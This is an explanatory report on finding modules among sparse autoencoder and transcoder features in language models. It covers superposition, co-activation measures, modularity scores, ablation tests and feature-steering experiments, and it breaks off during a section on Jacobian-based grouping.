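# Finding modules among sparse autoencoder and transcoder features in language models

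## What feature dictionaries and modules are

A feature dictionary is a set of directions that a small auxiliary network learns from the internal activity of a language model. Each direction, or feature, should correspond to one recognisable thing in the text, such as an apostrophe or a Polish surname. A module is a group of features that are more strongly tied to one another than to the rest of the dictionary. An analyst proposes such a group as a unit of the model's computation. Finding modules therefore simplifies the model twice, first into features and then into groups of features, and either step can introduce errors.

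The language models in this report are transformers, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons, and a neuron's activation is its value on a given token.

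### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The neuron's activation alone is not enough to tell which of the four is present.

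The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

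*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, share a single dimension, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features equal 1. At p = 0.05 that happens on one input in 400, and the readout accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are.

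Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

It is less certain that large language models do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition, and Bricken and colleagues constructed a counterexample. In their example, one neuron either fires or stays silent, and there are four mutually exclusive features, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though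 there is no superposition. Some apparent mixing also comes from shared word forms. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons active for both the river and financial senses of "bank" encode the word form itself. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Neurons may also be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons are polysemantic over their full range of activations, but about as easy to interpret as learned features when they fire most strongly. A dictionary can still be useful if superposition only partly explains how models represent features, but researchers then need to measure its advantage over neurons in each case.

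### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rebuilds it from a few features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

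The encoder, on the left, subtracts a fixed offset from x. For each feature, it then takes the dot product of the result with that feature's row of weights, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero. The vector z holds the activation of every feature in the dictionary, which has many more features than x has entries. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the products to get the reconstruction x̂.

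Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature use by adding up the sizes of the activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also pulls all positive activations toward zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs only the first term of the loss. A third variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, an open collection for Google's Gemma models, and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama. In these dictionaries, hundreds of features out of 10,000 to 100,000 are active at a time.

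The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied 4,096 features learned from 512 neurons, while Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Neither number is a count of the features in the model, because a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting.

Many of the features seem to mean something. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a language model describe each feature and then predict its activations on new text from the description alone. SAE features scored well above the baselines in the early layers of the residual stream, but only slightly above them in the last layer. The reconstruction is also incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activations with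 their SAE's output, the prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one point and leaves open how an MLP turned one state into the next. A transcoder approximates that step. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) tested in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the vector x is the MLP's input, and the equations are almost the same as before:

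$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

An SAE trained on an MLP's input x is trained to reproduce x, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce what the MLP computes from x. The transcoder's encoder weights therefore describe what a feature responds to in the MLP's input, and its decoder weights describe what the feature adds to the output.

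This makes connections between features easy to calculate. Suppose feature i belongs to an earlier layer and feature j to a later one. On a given token, the direct contribution of i to j is

$$z_i \,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big),$$

where z_i is the activation of i, d_i its decoder direction and e_j the encoder direction of j. If the activation is 2 and the dot product 0.3, feature i adds 0.6 to the sum that determines whether j fires. Only the activation depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every input. Between two SAE features on either side of an MLP there is no such constant, because the path runs through the MLP's own neurons and changes with the input.

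The formula covers only the direct path at one token, and routes through attention need a separate term. Shi and colleagues add that the dot product is a property of the transcoder, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP well. A cross-layer transcoder extends the design by letting each feature take its input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Analysts use such features to build attribution graphs, which record how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output for one prompt.

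### From a list of features to modules

A dictionary of 16,000 features is small by present standards, but it contains about 128 million pairs of features. Labeling every feature well would not show which pairs matter. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) describes three practical problems: many of the most active features track punctuation or formatting, related ideas are spread over several features, and a single sentence can activate thousands of features across the residual stream.

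A module would shorten the description. It would also commit the analyst to a prediction, such as that removing the group disturbs one kind of behaviour and leaves others alone. Some mechanisms are also visible only at the level of the group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes one among the ordinary neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons in six layers promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing several of them disrupts the model's prediction, but removing any one does almost no damage because the others make up for it, so someone testing neurons one at a time would have dismissed all six.

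Features can belong together in at least three senses. One is co-activation, which means that they fire on the same tokens or in the same passages. Measuring it requires only a record of when each feature is active.

Features may also influence one another, so that changing one changes a later one. The transcoder product above is one measure of this influence. Another is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each output feature changes per small change in each input feature.

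Two features may also have the same effect on the output, such as raising the probability of a closing bracket. The text that makes a feature fire is a poor guide to its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which act directly on the tokens that the model generates. One feature in that study fires strongly on the word "primary", but amplifying it at high strength made the model repeat "school".

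A grouping in one of these senses need not match a grouping in another, so a claim to have found modules means little unless the sense is specified. Two features in the same transcoder layer may fire together constantly, but neither can influence the other at that token because the encoder computes both at once from the same input. If one feature strongly suppresses a later one, the two may seldom be active together despite the strong influence. Two features that promote a closing bracket, one in program code and one in ordinary prose, may never occur in the same document. Because these relations can differ, Winnicki and colleagues built two graphs over one set of features from a biology textbook. Their co-occurrence graph records which concepts recur together across the book, and their transcoder graph traces which concepts support which others in a chosen sentence.

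### Feature graphs and the modularity score

The analyst records the ties between features, whatever their kind, in a weighted graph. Each node is a feature, and the weight of an edge is the strength of the tie between the two features it joins. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges. Edges based on co-activation or similarity of effect have no direction, but influence runs from one feature to another, so the analyst must either keep the direction or decide how to discard it.

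Dividing the graph then requires a standard for a good division. Few edges between groups will not do, as Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, because putting every node into one group leaves no edges between groups at all. His standard is fewer edges between groups than chance would produce. The modularity score Q expresses this as the share of edge weight inside groups, minus the share expected if edges were placed at random with the same node degrees. For a graph without weights, *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives it group by group:

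$$Q = \sum_{\alpha} \left[ \frac{l_\alpha}{M} - \left( \frac{d_\alpha}{2M} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here M is the number of edges in the graph, l_α is the number of edges inside group α, and d_α is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in α. If the edges have weights, sums of those weights replace the counts.

Take six features that form two triangles, with one edge joining a corner of the first to a corner of the second. There are seven edges. Let each triangle be a group. It contains three of the seven edges, so the first term is 3/7. Two of its nodes have degree 2 and the corner with the extra edge has degree 3, which makes 7 in all. Twice the number of edges is 14, and the second term is (7/14)², or 1/4. The two groups are alike, so

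$$Q = 2 \times \left( \frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4} \right) \approx 0.357 .$$

Other divisions of the same graph have a lower Q. With all six features in one group, Q is 1 − 1 = 0. Moving one of the joined corners into the other triangle's group gives about 0.122, and putting each feature in its own group gives −0.173. Q also depends on the edge weights. If the joining edge has weight 3 and the others keep weight 1, Q for the two-triangle division is only 2 × (3/9 − 1/4), or about 0.167.

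Algorithms that maximise Q search for such divisions in graphs with thousands of nodes. Analysts often use Q as a substitute for a measure they would prefer. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) wanted modules that could be separated by removing a few nodes. Finding these takes a lot of computation, so they used Q with the logarithms of influence weights instead. They obtained their features by rotating the activations, which gave no more features than dimensions. The method helped with two toy models but helped little with the language models they tried, where the interactions stayed dense.

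### Ablation and KL divergence

Q describes the graph, so to find out whether the model depends on a group, the analyst intervenes on the model. Ablation means setting chosen features or neurons to zero and measuring how the predictions change. For an SAE feature, this means subtracting its activation times its direction from the model's activation vector. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell most, which fits because "s" follows the apostrophe in many possessives and in words like "let's".

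A single number for the whole change is the KL divergence between the original distribution over next tokens, p, and the distribution after the intervention, q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If an ablation changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04 with natural logarithms. If the ablation changes them to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. The order of the distributions matters, and here the original comes first.

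When Shilov and colleagues removed the six "an" neurons on prompts ending in "an", the median divergence was 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept those six, plus four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers. The median divergence was 0.053. These results show that the six neurons are necessary for the prediction and, together with the other four, sufficient within their layers.

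### The order of work

The analyst first chooses a dictionary, because its type, width and layers determine which features can be nodes in the graph. The analyst then chooses an edge measure, which defines what it means for features to belong together. The next steps are to divide the graph into groups and test those groups by ablation on text not used to form them.

Groups that pass may still be partly a product of the dictionary. Feature splitting, for example, can turn one feature into a cluster of near-copies that looks like a module, so the analyst has to check whether the same groups appear with a different dictionary. The last step is to run the same procedure on the model's neurons. This comparison matters because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in the late layers of several Gemma models, more than half of all transcoder feature activations came from features that closely match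 a single neuron.

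## Grouping features that fire together

Co-activation graphs take less compute to build than other feature graphs, because they need no gradients and no interventions on the model. The resulting groups depend on four choices: the span of text within which two features count as firing together, which features to leave out, how to score a pair, and whether to use a whole corpus or a few prompts.

### Tokens or longer stretches of text

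The analyst must first decide when a feature counts as firing. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, required an activation above 1. However, maximum activation varies widely between features, so a fixed cut-off may exclude one feature altogether and count another as firing almost every time. For this reason, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared each activation with the feature's own maximum and counted the feature as active at 20% of that maximum or more.

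The smallest unit for counting how often features fire together is the token. Two features that fire on the same tokens usually respond to the same word or to the same position in a phrase. A feature for Python's `def` keyword and a feature for closing brackets may never fire on the same token, even though both fire throughout most program files, so counting by token leaves them unconnected. It also leaves narrow features unconnected when they split a broader feature between them and so never fire on the same token. Counting by passage can connect the features in both cases.

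Li and colleagues wanted features that belong to the same kind of document, so they counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. Winnicki and colleagues marked a feature as present in a sentence of their biology textbook if its strongest activation there passed a threshold specific to that feature. They counted the feature as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any of its sentences.

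Longer units make rare features look common. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it fires somewhere in a block of 256 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Two unrelated features like this would both fire in about 85% of blocks. Real features fire in bursts, which lowers these figures, but unrelated features still have many chances to fire in the same long unit. Winnicki and colleagues measured the resulting loss of detail by the share of edge weight joining features with the same dominant chapter, which fell from 87% when they counted by sentence to 81% by paragraph, 58% by subchapter and 23% by chapter.

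### Features that fire too often

Some features fire on a large share of tokens, so they co-occur with nearly everything. If they stay in the graph, they connect groups that otherwise have little in common. The simplest remedy is to remove features above a density limit, where density is the share of tokens in a large corpus on which a feature fires. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 1%, taken from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue that classes features below that density as sparse and interpretable.

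A density limit also removes features that the model needs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and found evidence that they track meaningful information in the residual stream. When Deng and colleagues ablated dense features in preliminary experiments, the model's output became incoherent in grammar and meaning. A graph without these features may still describe how the model handles Nigeria or French, but it leaves out some of the features that keep the output coherent.

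Winnicki and colleagues filtered features by subject matter instead. They compared each feature's activity on the biology textbook with its activity on a history textbook and a geology textbook. They dropped features that were too weak in the biology text and scored the rest on how much more active they were in biology than in the other books and how concentrated they were in particular parts of the biology book. The top 30,000 went on to an automated review, which checked whether example sentences showed the concept in the feature's description, whether the concept belonged to biology, and whether it fitted biology better than the comparison texts.

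Such a filter can remove features that fire on punctuation or general textbook prose, even when a density limit would keep them. But the score is higher for features that concentrate in particular subchapters, so the filter itself contributes to any later match between the graph and the book's table of contents, which limits what that match can prove.

### Jaccard, phi and Pearson

Suppose that feature i fires on n_i tokens out of N, feature j fires on n_j, and both fire on n_ij. The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires:

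$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}} .$$

It runs from 0, for features that never meet, to 1, for features that always fire together. It takes no account of how often the two would meet by chance. The phi coefficient does:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{N\,n_{ij} - n_i\,n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\,n_j\,(N-n_j)}} .$$

Two independent features should fire together on about n_i n_j / N tokens. When they fire together on exactly that many, the numerator of phi is zero, so phi is zero. Phi is positive for features that fire together more often than this and negative for features that do so less often.

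Both measures reduce each activation to a yes or a no. The Pearson correlation keeps the size of the activations. If x_t and y_t are the activations of the two features on token t, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}} .$$

The Pearson correlation between two features' activations is high when they rise and fall together. Phi is the same correlation, computed after converting each activation to 1 (active) or 0 (inactive).

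Different measures of co-firing can rank the same two pairs of features in opposite orders. For example, in a sample of 10,000 tokens, the features in one pair might fire on 100 and 80 tokens and share 40 of them. In another pair, each feature might fire on 5,000 tokens and share 2,500 with the other, which is the overlap expected if they fired independently.

| | Rare, related pair | Frequent, unrelated pair |
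|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which each feature fires | 100 and 80 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| Shared tokens | 40 | 2,500 |
| Shared tokens expected by chance | 0.8 | 2,500 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.44 | 0 |

The related features fire together fifty times as often as chance predicts. Their Jaccard similarity is 40/140, or 0.29, while the unrelated pair's is 2,500/7,500, or 0.33. A graph weighted by Jaccard similarity therefore gives the unrelated pair the stronger edge. Phi is 392,000 divided by about 886,000, or 0.44, for the related pair and zero for the unrelated pair.

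This fault matters much less once the frequent features are removed. Two unrelated features that fire on 100 tokens each should share about one token, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005. Jaccard is therefore a reasonable choice only after applying a strict density limit. The problem returns when co-firing is counted by long passage instead of by token, because even rare features then fire in many passages.

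Li and colleagues also tried the simple matching coefficient, the share of cases in which two features agree, meaning both fire or both stay silent. It works poorly for sparse features. Two features that fire on 100 and 80 of the 10,000 tokens and never fire together still agree on 9,820 of them, for a score of 0.98.

Phi can also miss a relation between two features when one is much narrower than the other. If a broad feature fires on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, and a narrow one fires on only 10, all of them among those 1,000, phi is only 0.09 and Jaccard is 0.01. Balcells and colleagues used two one-sided measures that can detect such a relation between a feature and one in the next layer. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does. If the broad feature is in the earlier layer, necessity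 is 1 and sufficiency is 0.01.

With these measures they found patterns that resemble logic gates in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model from OpenAI. A feature for Estonia in layer 2 fires almost only when two features in layer 1 both fire, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for Estonian place names. A feature for the word "Life" in layer 1 fires almost whenever either of two features in layer 0 does, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". The measures record only when the features fire, so the resemblance is statistical.

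### Graphs from a whole corpus

A graph built from a large and varied corpus can show relationships between features that hold across many contexts, but sparse features require a lot of text. Balcells and colleagues had 24,576 features in each layer of GPT-2 small and about 6 billion possible edges between adjacent layers. They treated pairs with ten or fewer shared tokens as never co-active, since a correlation from so few cases may be due to chance. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were at or below this threshold with 2 million tokens of text, and 86% still were with 10 million. They chose 10 million tokens after finding that Pearson scores from 100 million differed by only 0.00019 on average. But most pairs in that average have scores near zero, so it is weak evidence about the few strong pairs that become edges.

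Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 features from layer 12 of the small model Gemma 2 2B, using text from 50,000 documents. They used spectral clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters based on how similar the items are to each other. They called the clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one contained features active on code and mathematics and the other features active on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split mainly into one part for chat, dialogue and other short texts and another for scientific papers.

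The lobes came only from records of firing, so the features' decoder directions could serve as a separate check. Li and colleagues clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how much the two clusterings agreed beyond chance. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features it had not seen, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Of the co-occurrence measures, phi gave the best match in both tests, though all of them found the lobe for code and mathematics.

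These numbers rule out coincidence but are less informative about how strong the relation is, because with thousands of features even a modest relation would differ greatly from chance. The lobes are also very coarse. A group covering a third or half of the dictionary identifies a type of document, which a model could process with many separate mechanisms.

Winnicki and colleagues obtained a finer map by restricting the text to one book and the features to one subject. They took SAE features from layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model, scored pairs within each layer by Jaccard similarity and linked each feature to its strongest neighbours. Features for inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system fell into different regions of the graph. Within the respiratory region, features for the four subchapters overlapped, but each subchapter had its own centre. Both matches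 with the book's structure partly result from how the features were filtered.

Edges need to be interpreted as carefully as nodes. Winnicki and colleagues found an edge between a feature described as "yellow" and another for national parks. Most of the sentences in which both fired were about Yellowstone. An analyst who read only the two descriptions could have mistaken the edge for a link between colour and landscape.

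When features come from several layers, many groups are just one feature repeated across layers. Balcells and colleagues divided their graphs with Louvain and Leiden, two algorithms that search for divisions with a high modularity score. The simple groups were often long chains with one feature per layer, all firing on nearly the same tokens. One chain consists of features for the word "panic" in the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between each feature and the next. The residual stream probably carries one direction through the layers, and each layer's SAE learns it separately. Such a chain would score well as a module in any co-activation graph, but it may contain no computation beyond the first layer.

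One of the more informative groups contains a layer-2 feature that responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a layer-4 feature that responds only to evidence in court. Another contains features related to C++. One group from Pearson correlations mixes two unrelated names, "allen" and "adams".

The clusters found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke found clusters of GPT-2 small features that fired together and mapped out interpretable regions of the activation space. The clusters became smaller and less common as the dictionary grew, which suggested to Clarke that they arise from the coarse features of small dictionaries. It is therefore doubtful that a cluster found at only one dictionary size is a unit of the model.

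### Direct and indirect ties

Pairwise scores cannot distinguish a direct relationship between two features from one that runs through a third. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C. If A and C are related only through B, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A graph that links every pair with a correlation above 0.5 will link all three pairs. A chain from A to B to C describes them better, because once B's activation is known, A's activation doesn't further help predict C's.

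A conditional-dependence graph links two features only if they remain dependent after accounting for all the others. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) gives a practical way to estimate such a graph. The analyst predicts each variable from all the others with the LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. The variables with nonzero coefficients become the predicted variable's neighbours in the graph. If the variables have a joint normal distribution and the graph is sparse, the method recovers the right neighbours as the sample grows.

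*preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, an online write-up, describes how to adapt this to a dictionary of 131,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. Running each regression on all the other features would take too much compute, so the procedure first picks candidate neighbours by correlation. It then runs the LASSO for each feature and keeps an edge between two features only if each one's regression selects the other. The author repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of web text, each time with a control that shuffled every feature's activations separately to destroy any real association.

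The control was essential because it showed that almost the entire graph from a single run could have been noise. Across the 30 repeats, 204,609 edges appeared at least once, but 196,273 were expected by chance, based on the shuffled data. Another count found that 57,047 edges appeared at least twice, compared with 1,981 expected by chance, a false discovery rate of about 3.5%. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30 repeats.

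Those 302 edges joined 227 features. Some formed small separate groups with a clear theme: nine features for possessive pronouns, nine for forms of "to be" with descriptive context, and five for "has been". Many of the smallest groups seemed to be duplicates of one feature. The largest connected piece had 98 features, and the communities within it often included a feature that did not fit. The strictest standard thus left mostly features for basic English grammar, a small part of what a 27-billion-parameter model represents.

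*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a later paper from 2026, applied the same combination of screening, LASSO and random controls to general web text and to a biology dataset. The graphs were sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and those from the two datasets shared only part of their structure. Neither raw correlations nor the similarity of decoder directions explained the graphs well, so the regressions add information that these simpler measures miss.

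SAE activations are zero most of the time and far from normally distributed, so the guarantee for normal variables does not carry over. Because the method first screens pairs by correlation, it can remove edges from a correlation graph but cannot add pairs that the screen missed. When features are near-duplicates, the LASSO may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. The experiments measured how stable edges are when the same text is resampled, which does not show that the division into modules is equally stable.

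### Modules from a few prompts

Deng and colleagues worked at a smaller scale, building a separate graph for each prompt and then testing the resulting groups by changing the model's activations. Each prompt applied a relation to a concept, as in "the capital of China". The three tasks covered the capital, currency and main language of 10 countries; the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 words; and five transformations of 8 verbs. Gemma 2 2B answered every prompt correctly before any intervention.

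The procedure for one prompt runs as follows.

1. Write a prompt with three solved examples and one open question. For capitals, the examples are Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and the last sentence stops where the capital of China should come.
2. Run the prompt through the model and record the activations of the 16,384 SAE features in each layer.
3. In each layer, keep every feature that ranks among the five most active on at least one token.
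4. Join a feature to one in the next layer if their Pearson correlation across the tokens of the prompt is above 0.9.
5. Remove features with a density above 0.01, along with any feature that has no edges left.
6. Split the graph into connected components, which are sets of features linked by some path of edges.
7. Ablate each component in turn and measure the KL divergence.

The sixth step needs no modularity score because the high correlation threshold and the density limit have already split the graph into separate components. In the seventh step, two or three components usually had a much larger effect than the rest.

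A correlation above 0.9 is much easier to reach here than in a corpus, because the prompt has only a few dozen tokens and a sparse feature may fire on just one of them. If two features each fire only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one fires. Step 4 therefore groups features that respond to the same few words, and the evidence that they form a unit has to come from the interventions.

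Deng and colleagues still had to choose by hand which components stood for which concept or relation. Neuronpedia's feature descriptions were an unreliable guide. No component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features with descriptions about Scotland. For the country task, they looked at how each ablation changed the model's answers. Removing the China component sharply reduced the probability of "Beijing" from 97%, and the leading answers became other countries' capitals (Madrid, Warsaw and Rome). Removing the component for capitals made the model more likely to name the country itself.

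This selection method failed on the other two tasks, where Deng and colleagues combined several components to represent each word, verb or relation. For countries and translation, they then kept only the features common to the components from different prompts. For verbs, steering worked better with a separate set for each prompt. They think one could replace these judgements with a simple rule that ranks components by KL divergence and keeps the features that the most influential ones share across prompts.

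Deng and colleagues steered the model by ablating the features for the concept or relation in the question and amplifying the features for another. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer matched the amplified features instead of the question. When they asked for the main language of China but ablated the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. When they asked for China's currency but changed the country to Nigeria and the relation to capital, it gave "Abuja" a probability of 70%. The table shows their average success rates.

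| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The steering prompts were plain questions without solved examples, so the components had to work outside the format in which they were found. But Deng and colleagues chose the steering strengths that gave the highest success rates, so the figures show how well the method can do after tuning.

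The verb task shows the method's limits. Steering to the first letter of a verb succeeded 81% of the time and steering to its capitalised form 31%, but steering to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that a component works by promoting a recognisable set of tokens, such as French words or currencies. No such set exists for synonyms, because nearly any word is a synonym of something. They think attention heads may handle such relations better, in which case a module made of residual-stream features would miss part of the mechanism.

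When Deng and colleagues repeated the country task with only the most influential feature for each concept and relation, it still succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. The full components did 10 to 15 percentage points better, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the model spreads concepts over populations of features. But the components may also do better because they push the model harder. A component can span many layers, and if it resembles the "panic" chain in GPT-2, amplifying all of it pushes the model repeatedly in nearly the same direction. A fair test would compare the component with a single feature amplified enough to give an equally large push.

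The components for countries were fairly specific. Ablating them left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Ablating the translation components lowered accuracy on other translation questions to 83% and did not affect the other tasks. Ablating the verb components did much broader damage, lowering accuracy to 73% on country questions, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. This much disruption to unrelated tasks makes them a poor candidate for a verb module, which is consistent with the weak steering results.

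Repeating the country task on the larger Gemma 2 9B gave similar success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. The method worked less well when Deng and colleagues applied it to another kind of dictionary, transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. It recovered some of the language features that other researchers had picked out by hand, but steering on the translation task succeeded only about 27% of the time. The original result also came from Gemma 2 2B, so its strength depends at least partly on the choice of dictionary or on how well the procedure suits it.

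### Common causes in the text

Two features can fire together because one drives the other or because something in the text activates both. In a recipe, features for ingredients, cooking times and instructions will all be active. The model might compute one of them from another or detect each from different words, and the co-activation counts would be the same in either case. Two later features can also fire together because an earlier feature drives both, even if neither affects the other.

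Better statistics only partly distinguish associations due to shared computation from those due to shared text. Shuffling the activations, as in the conditional-dependence work, destroys both kinds, so an edge that is stronger than in the shuffled control could be either. Conditioning on other features can remove a common cause only if some feature in the dictionary represents it well. Using several corpora reveals associations specific to one kind of document, but many regularities of English appear in all of them.

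Balcells and colleagues checked their graphs by ablating an earlier feature and measuring the change in a later one. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations to keep it from distorting the result. For all four of their similarity measures, more similar pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relation was weak, and weakest for Jaccard. The check can miss real causes when another feature makes up for the one removed, as happened with the six "an" neurons.

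*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, yet steering a single feature generally affected many concepts. Steering a group of features with one obvious theme could also affect many concepts.

One improvement, which Shilov and colleagues used in their co-occurrence graph of neurons, is to count how often two units both contribute to the output instead of how often they fire together. Two units that fire in the same text for unrelated reasons are then linked only if they also matter for the same predictions. This requires an estimate of each unit's influence, which firing records don't include.

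## Grouping features by the Jacobian between layers

The Jacobian supplies the estimate of influence that firing records lack. If one SAE encodes the input of an MLP and a second SAE encodes its output, the Jacobian is a table of derivatives with a column for each input feature j and a row for each output feature i:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}} .$$

Here s_x holds the activations of the input features and s_y those of the output features. If a Jacobian entry is 0.4, raising the input feature by 0.1 raises the output feature by about 0.04. A negative entry means the input feature suppresses the output feature. Two features that fire together only because they share a topic can have an entry near zero.

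A graph built from the entries of the Jacobian has edges only from input features to output features. Two input features therefore belong in the same module if they influence the same outputs.

### Why ordinary SAEs leave the Jacobian dense

Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over all the neurons in the MLP. If one unit of an input feature adds 0.5 to a neuron's input, the neuron's activation rises by 0.8 per unit of input, and one unit of that activation adds 0.25 to the output feature, then that neuron contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.1, to the entry. An MLP has thousands of neurons, so the entry is close to zero only if almost all of these contributions are small or they cancel out.

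Ordinary training doesn't encourage a sparse Jacobian. Researchers usually train the input and output SAEs separately, with losses that depend only on reconstruction and on the activations within each SAE. Few features fire in either SAE, but most active input features have some effect on most active output features. With 32 active features in each SAE, a single token can produce 1,024 edges.

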